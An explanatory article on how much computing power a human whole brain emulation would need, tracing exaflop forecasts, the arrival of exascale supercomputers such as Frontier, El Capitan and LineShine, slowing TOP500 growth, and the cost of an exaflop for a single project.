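# Exaflop computing and the computing power needed for a human brain emulation

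## What is a brain emulation, and what do petaflop and exaflop measure?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to identify its parts and how they connect, and build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. Nobody has yet done this for a human or mouse brain. Much of the later work starts from the plan that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) after a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

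Emulating a human brain would require better microscopes, better neuroscience and a very large computer. The computer is the easiest of these to forecast, because people have recorded computing speeds and prices for decades. Forecasters have therefore asked when machines would reach an exaflop (10^18 arithmetic operations a second), and whether an exaflop, or a petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop), would be enough for an emulation.

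AI forecasters took up the subject because the brain is the only system that can already do everything a human can do, so the computing power needed to match it might help predict when AI systems will catch up. Carlsmith (2020) investigated it for that reason in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, on behalf of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). However, a program could match the brain's abilities without copying any brain.

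### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. Each one has branches that collect signals from other neurons, and a fibre called the axon that carries its own signal away. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a synapse, the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is why neuroscientists mostly look for memories and skills there.

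The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that a sample that small only places the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and its counts imply an average of 61 to 73 billion. The brain also holds about 84 billion other cells, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of them are glia, which support the neurons and may have other functions.

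Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, so their number has to be estimated. A common method, which *On human nanoscale synaptome* uses, is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halve the result because every synapse joins two neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom use round numbers of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, but one of the estimates they collected from other writers gives 10^14 connections. Uncertainty about the number of neurons hardly affects a forecast of computing power, but uncertainty about the number of synapses matters more, because Sandberg and Bostrom think the workload of a detailed model probably grows with the number of synapses. If so, a tenfold error in the synapse count would produce a tenfold error in the computing power required.

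### Emulation and simulation

In everyday use the two words are nearly interchangeable. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces those results. They give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f under inputs I, and an output O that depends on the state:

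x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

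No brain model could meet the formal definition exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so a minute difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original behave differently. But living brains function despite being noisy, so they count a model as an emulation if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because the original might have behaved the same way.

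They also use "simulation" more loosely, for any model that has only some of the relevant properties of the thing it models. "Brain simulation" has that looser sense here and includes very large models whose neurons fire in a lifelike way but whose wiring is based on statistics, not copied from any individual brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success runs from a model that produces typical brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, through one that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, to one that is recognisably a particular individual and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. From here on, "whole brain emulation" means the last of these. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the separate question of whether it would be conscious.

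### Copying without understanding

Brain emulation rests on the hypothesis that one could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. This would require a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not an understanding of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythms that sweep across many neurons at once. If these rhythms matter for perception and arise from the behaviour of individual cells, a correct model of the cells will produce them, even if no one has a theory of them. Software emulators of old computers work in a similar way. They reproduce the contents of the machine's memory and the steps of its processor, and they run programs that the emulator's author may never have seen.

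The analogy is limited, because a brain has no specification like the one available to someone writing a computer emulator. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Somebody has to decide which data are relevant, and to know enough about the brain's larger-scale behaviour to tell whether the copy works. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still say that it is an open question which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Their candidates include glial cells, particular proteins and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe inferring what a neuron does from its structure as an unsolved problem.

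This bears directly on computing power. A team that does not know which details matter has to put more of them in.

### Levels of detail

A brain model's level of detail is the size of the smallest parts it represents. A coarse model might track the average activity of whole populations of neurons. A finer one represents each neuron as a single point that fires spikes. A compartment model, which is finer still, divides each neuron into many small pieces and calculates the voltage in each. More detailed models follow the concentrations of chemicals and proteins inside those pieces, and the most detailed models represent individual molecules.

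Each step down multiplies the number of things the computer must calculate, and usually how many times per second it must calculate them. Coarse models need far less computation, but the modeller has to understand more, because they must state correctly what all the omitted parts do together. A coarse model may also leave out something that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which is a reason for some caution about averaging over populations of neurons.

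A model can safely leave out detail below a given level if the behaviour at that level can be predicted without it, a property physicists call scale separation. A laser has this property because its light beam follows simple laws, so one can predict the beam without tracking each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks it because the small eddies keep altering the large ones. As Sandberg and Bostrom say, whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ.

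Nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed it between single spiking neurons and the chemistry inside pieces of neurons. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suspected that the first emulations would have to model protein complexes, and that later ones could mostly omit them once people had learned which details were unnecessary. This last possibility matters because the first working emulation may be a very different program from the one that needs the least computation. Here, an efficient emulation means one that uses the coarsest level of detail and the least computation that still reproduce the brain's behaviour.

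### What an exaflop is

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop machine 10^18, a thousand times as many. An exaflop machine running for a day does about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP of work, which would take a petaflop machine about two years and nine months.

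These speeds depend a good deal on who measures them and how. The standard measure is the Linpack score, which is a machine's performance in solving a dense system of linear equations, a large set of simultaneous equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*. The TOP500 project has used it to rank supercomputers since 1993. The score is always lower than the theoretical peak, the speed the machine would reach if every circuit were busy all the time. The current leader, China's LineShine, has a peak of 2.736 exaflops and a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that five machines in the November 2026 ranking score an exaflop or more.

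Supercomputers do well on Linpack because it keeps their arithmetic units busy with data stored nearby. Many scientific programs spend more time fetching data. On a test that resembles such programs, LineShine reached 22 petaflops, about one per cent of its Linpack score, and still came first. A brain model may well slow down in the same way, because it has to pass spikes between billions of neurons whose data are scattered across thousands of processors. Zanichelli and colleagues write that for brains the size of a mammal's, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors, rather than raw arithmetic. An exaflop Linpack score is therefore roughly an upper limit on the speed a brain modeller could get from that machine in 64-bit arithmetic.

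Linpack scores count operations on 64-bit numbers, which occupy 64 binary digits and hold about sixteen significant decimal digits. Numbers of 16 bits hold only about three, but they take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more per second. The American machine El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflops on ordinary Linpack and 16.7 on a version that does most of the work with short numbers and then refines the answer to full accuracy. LineShine, which has no special circuits for short numbers, gains much less, rising from 2.198 to 7.92. LineShine is therefore faster on the ordinary test and El Capitan on the other, so what "an exaflop computer" means depends on the length of the numbers.

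Chipmakers have been moving towards low precision to meet demand from AI. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are slower in 64-bit arithmetic than the Hopper chips they replaced. Most physical simulation needs 64-bit accuracy, as the HPL-MxP website explains, while machine learning gets good results with 32 bits or fewer. Brain models do not clearly belong to either group. Sandberg and Bostrom's storage estimates for the more detailed levels allow one byte (8 bits) for each quantity, which suggests that they did not think high accuracy was necessary. But it is easier to store a voltage in 8 bits than to update it in 8 bits thousands of times a second without accumulating rounding errors.

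### Four questions that people run together

"When will computers be powerful enough for brain emulation?" can mean at least four things.

It may mean when the world's most powerful computer first reaches an exaflop, whoever owns it and whatever it is for. By the Linpack measure, the first exaflop machine entered the ranking in 2022.

The question may be when a single project can afford an exaflop. In that case, the price of computing matters more than the speed record, because a scientist with a million dollars cannot buy El Capitan. Sandberg and Bostrom based their forecasts on how much computing a million dollars would buy, with a billion-dollar project as the alternative.

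The computing power needed for a brain emulation may mean the running compute, which is the number of FLOP/s needed to run one finished emulation at the speed of a living brain. It depends on the level of detail, and estimates for the coarsest and finest models differ by many powers of ten. A slower machine with enough memory could run the same model in slow motion. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of an exaflop.

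The computing needed for a brain emulation may also include research compute, which is all the computing used before a working emulation exists. This covers turning the scan into a wiring diagram, and fitting, which is adjusting a model's unknown parameters until its activity matches recordings from living tissue. It also covers tests and failed attempts. Sandberg and Bostrom's tables of storage and processing demands exclude research compute and are headed "emulation only". The size of the scan gives some idea of how much they might leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the images of one human brain to fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Even the lower figure is about 200,000 times the memory that Sandberg and Bostrom assign to a finished compartment model of the same brain, and the project's computers would have to process all the images before the emulation could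 run.

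## When were exaflop machines expected, and when did they arrive?

The first machine to reach a petaflop on Linpack was Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) gave its score as 1.026 petaflops, so an exaflop machine would have to be about 975 times as fast. Some forecasters estimated when one would arrive by extrapolating from past growth in supercomputer speed. Others examined the engineering obstacles to scaling up a machine like Roadrunner.

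### Extending the trend

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted an exponential curve to the TOP500 rankings from 1993 to 2008 and found that Linpack speeds had grown tenfold every 3.7 years. They call the time needed for a tenfold increase the "decade time", where "decade" means a factor of ten and not a period of ten years. If the leading machine has speed S₀ today and the decade time is D, the wait for a machine of speed S is

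D × log₁₀(S/S₀)

If computing speed grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the 975-fold step from Roadrunner to an exaflop takes 3.7 × log₁₀(975), or about 11 years, so the first exaflop machine should have appeared around the middle of 2019.

Sandberg and Bostrom's own table also gives 2019 as the supercomputer-based date for 10^18 FLOP/s. The dates in that column are when a trend line through Roadrunner reaches each speed. The column is labeled as the earliest year for $1 million, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so 2019 is really a date for the world's fastest machine.

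Supercomputers had been improving much faster than ordinary computers. The speed of a single off-the-shelf machine took about 7.1 years to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was probably because supercomputer builders were adding more processors to each machine as well as using faster ones. They noted that this might not last, because more processors need more electricity, cooling and floor space.

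They also projected the performance of the machine in 500th place, the slowest in the ranking, reasoning that a brain emulation project would very likely have access to a computer of at least that class. They started from 9.0 teraflops (0.009 petaflops) in 2008 and assumed a tenfold increase every 3.92 years, which would bring the 500th-place machine to an exaflop in about 2028.

### The obstacles engineers foresaw

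Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis on the limits of existing technology. He expected heat to become the main problem for highly parallel machines in ten to twenty years. He expected supercomputers in this "end game", beyond 2016, to reach between one and a thousand exaflops. Spreading the processors further apart makes them easier to cool, but messages between them take longer.

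The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency commissioned a fuller study, *ExaScale Computing Study* (Kogge et al., 2008), of the obstacles to a thousandfold increase in computing by 2015. Kogge and colleagues considered electrical power the most pervasive obstacle, and took about 20 megawatts as the limit for a machine that fills a data centre. The most efficient hardware in the June 2008 ranking did 488 million operations a second for each watt. An exaflop machine of that efficiency would have drawn about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

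Data movement was closely related to the power problem, because fetching a number from memory or another processor can take more energy than doing arithmetic on it. It can also take far more time. In a machine with more processors, a larger share of the numbers each one needs is stored elsewhere.

A very large machine also breaks down often, even if its parts are reliable. If it has 40,000 processors and each fails on average once in ten years, one will fail about every two hours. A calculation that runs for a week and needs every processor would never finish unless the software could handle failures.

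### Official targets and a bet

Governments and companies set dates regardless, and nobody in the table below met theirs.

| Who | Target for an exaflop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2018 | No machine in the ranking had reached an exaflop |
| Japan (the RIKEN research institute) | 2020 | Fugaku scored 0.442 exaflops |
| China | Second half of 2020 | Reports of a working machine by 2021, but no score in the ranking |
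| United States (Exascale Computing Project) | 2021 | Frontier, 2022 |
| Europe (EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing programme) | 2022 or 2023 | JUPITER, 2025 |

Japan's planners had wanted an exaflop machine that drew less than 30 megawatts. Fugaku draws 29.9 megawatts but delivers less than half an exaflop.

Intel's Aurora was supposed to be the first exaflop machine in the United States, but Frontier got there first in 2022. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* called Aurora "nearly-mythical" and "oft-delayed", and expected it within a year with a speed of up to 2 exaflops. Aurora became the country's second exaflop machine in 2024, with a score of 1.012 exaflops.

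Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who helped compile the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, had bet that nobody would reach an exaflop by 2020. He supported building exaflop machines but thought the problems of power and data movement would take longer to solve than the official plans allowed. By June 2014, performance growth in the TOP500 had slowed enough that other observers also doubted the 2020 date.

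### Frontier reaches an exaflop

On 30 May 2022, TOP500 announced that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had scored 1.102 exaflops. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) called it "the first true exascale machine" ("exascale" means a speed of an exaflop or more). Frontier was two and a half times as fast as Fugaku, which had led the ranking for two years. Its score was a quarter of the combined speed of all 500 machines in the ranking, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) put at 4.40 exaflops.

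Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts, very close to the limit Kogge and colleagues had set. It did 52 billion operations a second per watt, about 107 times as many as the best hardware of 2008. Frontier was about a thousand times faster than Roadrunner. Better efficiency accounts for roughly a factor of a hundred of that increase, and higher power use for most of the remaining factor of ten.

Much of the gain in efficiency came from accelerators, chips that do the same operation on many numbers at once and so spend less energy on organising the work. Most descend from the graphics processors (GPUs) that chipmakers developed for computer games. Roadrunner was an earlier step in this direction, using an advanced version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that scientists could benefit from hardware that a mass market had paid for, if they adapted their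 software to it.

The builders made less progress on data movement. They put processors and memory closer together and linked them with faster networks, which was enough for Linpack. On HPCG, the TOP500's test for data-heavy programs, Frontier reaches 14.05 petaflops, while Fugaku, with a third of Frontier's Linpack score, reaches 16.00. The best HPCG result has risen by only 38 per cent since June 2022, to LineShine's 22 petaflops. No machine has reached an exaflop on HPCG, and LineShine would have to be 45 times faster to do so.

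Operators cope with hardware failures by having long-running programs save a copy of their state at regular intervals. After a failure, the program restarts from the last copy, using the processors that still work. This loses some time and requires a great deal of storage.

### Was Frontier really the first?

Frontier may not have been the first exaflop machine, since two Chinese machines may well have passed an exaflop in 2021. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that China "by many accounts" had two exascale machines in operation, one of them for more than a year. Other reports identify them as Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Their owners had submitted neither to the TOP500, which Tom's Hardware attributed to political tension between China and the United States. Without official scores, outsiders cannot compare the machines' speed with Frontier's,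 and Tom's Hardware noted some doubt about whether they reached an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic.

Some earlier claims to an exaflop used a looser definition. In 2018 scientists used Summit, another Oak Ridge machine, to analyse genetic data at 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second, but these were not the 64-bit operations that Linpack counts. In March 2020 the combined speed of the home computers that volunteers lent to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, passed an exaflop. But home computers exchange data over the internet far too slowly to work as a single machine on a problem as tightly connected as brain emulation. In June 2020 Fugaku reached 1.42 exaflops on a version of Linpack that uses shorter numbers.

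Simon won his bet by about a year and a half on the standard Linpack score. If the terms had allowed lower-precision numbers, he would have lost because of Fugaku.

### Five exaflop machines

Four more machines have since joined Frontier in the ranking. The scores and power figures here come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June list. Efficiency is the score divided by the power.

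| Machine | Country | First ranked above an exaflop | Linpack score (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Billion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | June 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | United States | June 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |
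| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |

Frontier's score is higher than in 2022 because its operators have since enlarged the machine and measured it again. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, entered the list at 1.742 exaflops and scored higher when measured again. Its planners had hoped for 2 exaflops in early 2023. JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, reached 1.000 exaflops in a new measurement. It was the first ranked exaflop machine outside the United States, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). It is almost as fast as Aurora but uses about two-fifths of the electricity.

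LineShine, in Shenzhen, first appeared in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, in first place. It was the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017. It uses a Chinese-designed processor with 304 cores. The other four machines all rely on accelerators, but LineShine has none, and TOP500 describes it as the first machine to exceed two exaflops with general-purpose processors alone. Even so, it is about as efficient as Frontier was in 2022, so accelerators no longer seem essential for an exaflop.

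The top ten machines on the November 2026 list are the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 are new. TOP500 (2026) calls this the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". Turnover used to be far higher. The machine in last place in June 2008 would have ranked 200th six months earlier.

### How good were the forecasts?

The prediction that an exaflop machine would exist before 2040 came true about eighteen years ahead of that date. Sandberg and Bostrom's trend line was about three years early, or about two if the reports from China are accepted. That is a good result for an eleven-year extrapolation from a single curve, and it was closer than the 2018 target set by Intel, a chipmaker.

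The forecast was wrong by only three years, but the error in speed was large. A machine on the trend line would have reached 6.2 exaflops by June 2022, 5.7 times Frontier's score. When computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the amount needed shifts the date only a little, so Sandberg and Bostrom did not worry much about errors in their estimates of the brain's requirements. They reckoned that needing ten times as much computing would delay an emulation by about five years. But that holds only while growth continues at roughly the old rate.

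Had the trend lasted until June 2026, the leading machine would have reached about 75 exaflops. The actual leader, LineShine, is 34 times slower. The trend line reached LineShine's score in late 2020, so the lag behind the trend has grown from three years to almost six. The forecast for the 500th machine was much further off. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula gives about 350 petaflops for that machine by June 2026, but it scored 2.66, less than a hundredth as much.

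DeBenedictis's range of 1 to 1,000 exaflops still fits the facts. It was so wide that it could hardly have been wrong, but he was right about heat.

### Where growth has slowed

The speed of the leading machine rises in jumps, so the growth rate depends heavily on which years are compared. The TOP500 lists of June 2008, June 2022 and June 2026 make a fair comparison because each had a new machine in first place. The table gives the Linpack scores in petaflops from the three list summaries, and the decade times (the time per tenfold increase) calculated from them.

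| | June 2008 | June 2022 | June 2026 | Decade time 2008–2022 | Decade time 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st machine | 1.026 | 1,102 | 2,198 | 4.6 years | 13 years |
| 100th machine | 0.0188 | 5.39 | 21.85 | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 500th machine | 0.0090 | 1.65 | 2.66 | 6.2 years | 19 years |
| All 500 together | 11.7 | 4,400 | 18,730 | 5.4 years | 6.4 years |

Growth had already fallen well below the old rate before Frontier arrived. Since 2022 it has nearly stopped at the top and bottom of the list, though the figures of 13 and 19 years are rough because they are based on only four years of data. But the speed needed for a place in the top hundred has quadrupled since 2022, and so has the combined speed of all 500 machines. Supercomputing centres have kept buying large machines, but they have not built one ten times larger than Frontier, and they are replacing the small machines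 at the bottom more slowly than they used to.

Electricity is probably a large part of the reason the speed record has grown more slowly. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and draws twice as much power, so the whole increase in speed came from using more power. The most efficient machine in June 2022 did 62.7 billion operations a second per watt. The most efficient in June 2026, a small French system called KAIROS, does 73.3 billion, which is 17 per cent more. Between 2008 and 2022, the best efficiency had grown tenfold every 6.6 years. Roadrunner's successors could become a thousand times faster because most of the increase came from better chips. Without better chips, a machine ten times as fast as LineShine would need more than 400 megawatts.

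According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 attributes the record low turnover of November 2026 to AI data centre owners buying up the available memory and other components, rather than to slower technical progress. This is plausible for the past year or two, but it cannot explain the whole decline, since growth was already slowing in 2014, long before AI companies were buying on this scale.

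Sandberg and Bostrom expected physical limits to constrain growth in computing power eventually, but thought market changes, such as weaker demand, more expensive factories or longer development times, were more likely to end it. Their main worry for brain emulation was that the mass market might move towards hardware less suited to it. Chipmakers' shift towards lower-precision numbers may be an example.

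### Prospects for 10^21 FLOP/s

The next milestone is a zettaflop, or a thousand exaflops. Extending the old trend from Roadrunner puts the first zettaflop machine in 2030, which now looks unachievable. If speeds grew tenfold every 3.7 years from LineShine's level, it would arrive in 2036. It would arrive around 2039 at the average growth rate of 2008 to 2022, and in the early 2060s at the rate since 2022.

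In 2018 Chinese scientists predicted a zettaflop machine for 2035. To meet that date from LineShine's level, speeds would have to grow tenfold about every 3.6 years, slightly faster than they did in the best years of the TOP500. China's National University of Defense Technology has proposed that such a machine run on 100 megawatts and perform 10 trillion operations a second for each watt. That is 136 times the efficiency of KAIROS, the most efficient machine of 2026. Reaching it would take until about 2040 at the pace of 2008 to 2022. It would take more than a century at the pace since 2022, though the present pace is no basis for a forecast so far ahead.

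Someone could build a zettaflop machine now with a very large number of today's chips. Even at KAIROS's efficiency, it would draw about 13.6 gigawatts, more than 300 times as much as LineShine.

Ordinary logic circuits discard information at almost every step, and discarding a bit always releases at least a certain amount of heat. Reversible logic is an alternative that avoids this by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Sandberg and Bostrom listed it among the candidates to replace today's chips, along with superconducting and optical circuits. They noted that the best reversible circuits of the time gave off a hundred times more heat than the theoretical minimum. They were fairly optimistic that a successor would be found, because computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits without a lasting break in growth. Eighteen years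 later, all five exaflop machines still use conventional semiconductor chips.

All of this concerns 64-bit arithmetic on a ranked machine. A zettaflop is much closer in lower-precision arithmetic. ITPro, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the two largest AI data centres together hold the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. One H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which puts each site's theoretical peak at roughly a zettaflop. An H100 is about fifteen times slower in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither site appears among TOP500's ten leading machines.

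## When can a single project afford an exaflop?

A brain emulation project would need time on an exaflop machine, but governments own most of the fastest computers and bought them for other work. The US Department of Energy uses El Capitan to check the safety and reliability of the country's nuclear weapons, according to Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500*. Other machines are open to outside scientists, but time on them is rationed. Lux, a new system at Oak Ridge with just over 500 nodes (groups of processors that work as a unit), offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of those go to a US government programme for AI-assisted science, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A project that won a tenth of all the hours could run about 40 nodes all year.

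Sandberg and Bostrom thought a brain emulation project might share a supercomputer and its cost with other projects. They put the price of a machine near the bottom of the TOP500 at about $10 million, and noted that neuroscientists had already used several of the top machines. Sharing would suit short runs, but an emulation running at the speed of a living brain would occupy its share of the machine for as long as the project kept it running, so the project would need to buy or rent that computing power for itself.

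### The two sets of dates

For each level of brain detail, Sandberg and Bostrom give two dates under the heading "Earliest year, $1 million". For 10^18 FLOP/s, the dates are 2042 assuming commodity computers and 2019 assuming supercomputers. The appendix to their paper contains the formulas needed to check them.

The commodity formula starts from 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007:

FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

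Here t is the year, and 5.6 is the number of years in which the instructions per second that a dollar buys grew tenfold. The factor of 0.88 allows for slightly slower growth in floating-point arithmetic. Together they give a decade time of about 6.4 years. An exaflop for $1 million means 10^12 FLOP/s per dollar, so

t = 2007 + 6.36 × log₁₀(10^12 / (2.33 × 10^6)) = 2007 + 35.8 = 2042.8

This agrees with the printed date of 2042 if Sandberg and Bostrom dropped the decimals, and the other rows of the column agree in the same way. The date is very uncertain, because their 95 per cent range for the 5.6-year figure runs from 3.5 to 8.7 years, which would put the million-dollar exaflop anywhere from 2029 to 2062. They also measured Linpack speed per dollar directly and found a decade time of 7.7 years, which would give 2050 from the same starting point.

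The supercomputer price formula starts from Roadrunner, which delivered 1.026 petaflops for about $100 million:

FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

An exaflop for $1 million then arrives at

t = 2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(10^12 / (10.26 × 10^6)) = 2008 + 18.5 = 2026.5

The printed date of 2019 is more than seven years earlier because it is based on the speed of the fastest machine, without accounting for its price. Counting Roadrunner as a $100 million computer instead of a $1 million one adds two decade times, or 7.4 years, to every date. The last column of the table below includes this correction, which is calculated from Sandberg and Bostrom's price formula but does not appear in their paper. The speeds are those they assign to increasingly detailed models of the brain.

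| Speed (FLOP/s) | Printed date, commodity computers | Printed date, supercomputers | Date from the supercomputer price formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's adjustment for a larger budget has the same problem. For a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion, they subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. That would put a billion-dollar exaflop computer in 2008, when that much money would have bought about ten Roadrunners, or 10 petaflops. For commodity computers they subtract 19.1 years, which gives a more sensible date of late 2023.

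They warn that supercomputer prices are hard to determine and that their formula could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In 2007, a small home-built cluster called Microwulf cost $48 per billion FLOP/s, while a Sun mainframe cost more than $496. A tenfold error in price shifts a projected date by 3.7 years, so the missing factor of 100 matters more than the tenfold spread they describe.

Later readers mostly took the printed dates at face value. Popular accounts of mind uploading have reprinted the supercomputer column on its own, still labelled as the cost of a $1 million machine. Some writers on AI left out the price and said that, if computing kept improving at the usual rate, there would be enough for a model of spiking neurons by 2019. This is closer to what the 2019 date means. The same writers gave 2029 for a model that includes the brain's chemistry, but that date comes from Sandberg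 and Bostrom's table of memory requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom give 2044 as the date for enough processing power.

### The price of a 64-bit exaflop

The Department of Energy approved El Capitan in 2019 as a $600 million project, according to Capacity Media. Its current Linpack score is 1.809 exaflops, so a 64-bit exaflop cost about $330 million. The final cost may differ from $600 million, but it would have to be far lower to bring an exaflop near $1 million.

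At Roadrunner's price, an exaflop would have cost about $97 billion. The price fell roughly 300-fold between 2008 and El Capitan's first appearance in the ranking in 2024, or tenfold about every 6.7 years, without adjusting for inflation. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer formula predicted that the price would reach El Capitan's level in 2017, and their formula for commodity computers predicted late 2026. The more cautious commodity forecast was closer, even though El Capitan is a supercomputer. It was also about right in predicting a billion-dollar exaflop in late 2023.

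The purchase price leaves out electricity. El Capitan draws about 16 megawatts for each exaflop, which costs about $1,600 an hour at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A project with $1 million could therefore power one exaflop for less than four weeks, even if the machine were free.

### Cheaper exaflops from AI chips

An exaflop is much cheaper in low-precision arithmetic. Lux, which uses AI chips, has a speed of 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, but Tom's Hardware reports peaks of 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers.

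Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A 16-bit exaflop takes about a thousand H100s, which would cost about $26 million. An 8-bit exaflop takes half as many.

Newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Epoch AI rates each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each number. On that measure, the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar. For 16-bit numbers, dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, so an exaflop costs about $11 million.

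| Hardware | 64-bit exaflop | 16-bit exaflop | 8-bit exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, whole project | $330 million | | |
| H100 at its 2025 price, chips only | $390 million | $26 million | $13 million |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025, chips only | | $11 million | $6 million |

If H100s are fifteen times slower at 64 bits than at 16, their 64-bit price is slightly higher than El Capitan's, even though it covers only the chips. AI chips are therefore much cheaper only for a brain model that can run at lower precision.

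The low-precision prices understate what an exaflop would really cost. They are based on theoretical peak speed, which real programs do not reach, and they leave out the rest of the server. The conversion also assumes that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. Some recent chips gain more than that at 4 bits, so converting their 4-bit rating makes them look too cheap at 16 bits. Google's TPU v6e comes out at $4.4 million for a 16-bit exaflop, but Epoch AI's figure for it is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside buyer would probably pay more.

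These exaflops also come with little memory. Lux has 1.1 petabytes of fast memory on its accelerators, or about 55 terabytes for each 8-bit exaflop. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking-neuron model of the human brain would take 8,000 terabytes. Storing the model in accelerator memory would take about seven machines the size of Lux, even if the model required little arithmetic. A project could use slower, cheaper memory instead, but then the processors would spend more time waiting for data.

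In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether to count the speed of consumer graphics chips, which cost around $0.20 per billion FLOP/s in 2008. At that price, an exaflop would have cost $200 million, about 500 times less than at Roadrunner's price. They thought such chips could make emulation cheaper by several powers of ten if programmers could make a brain model run well on them.

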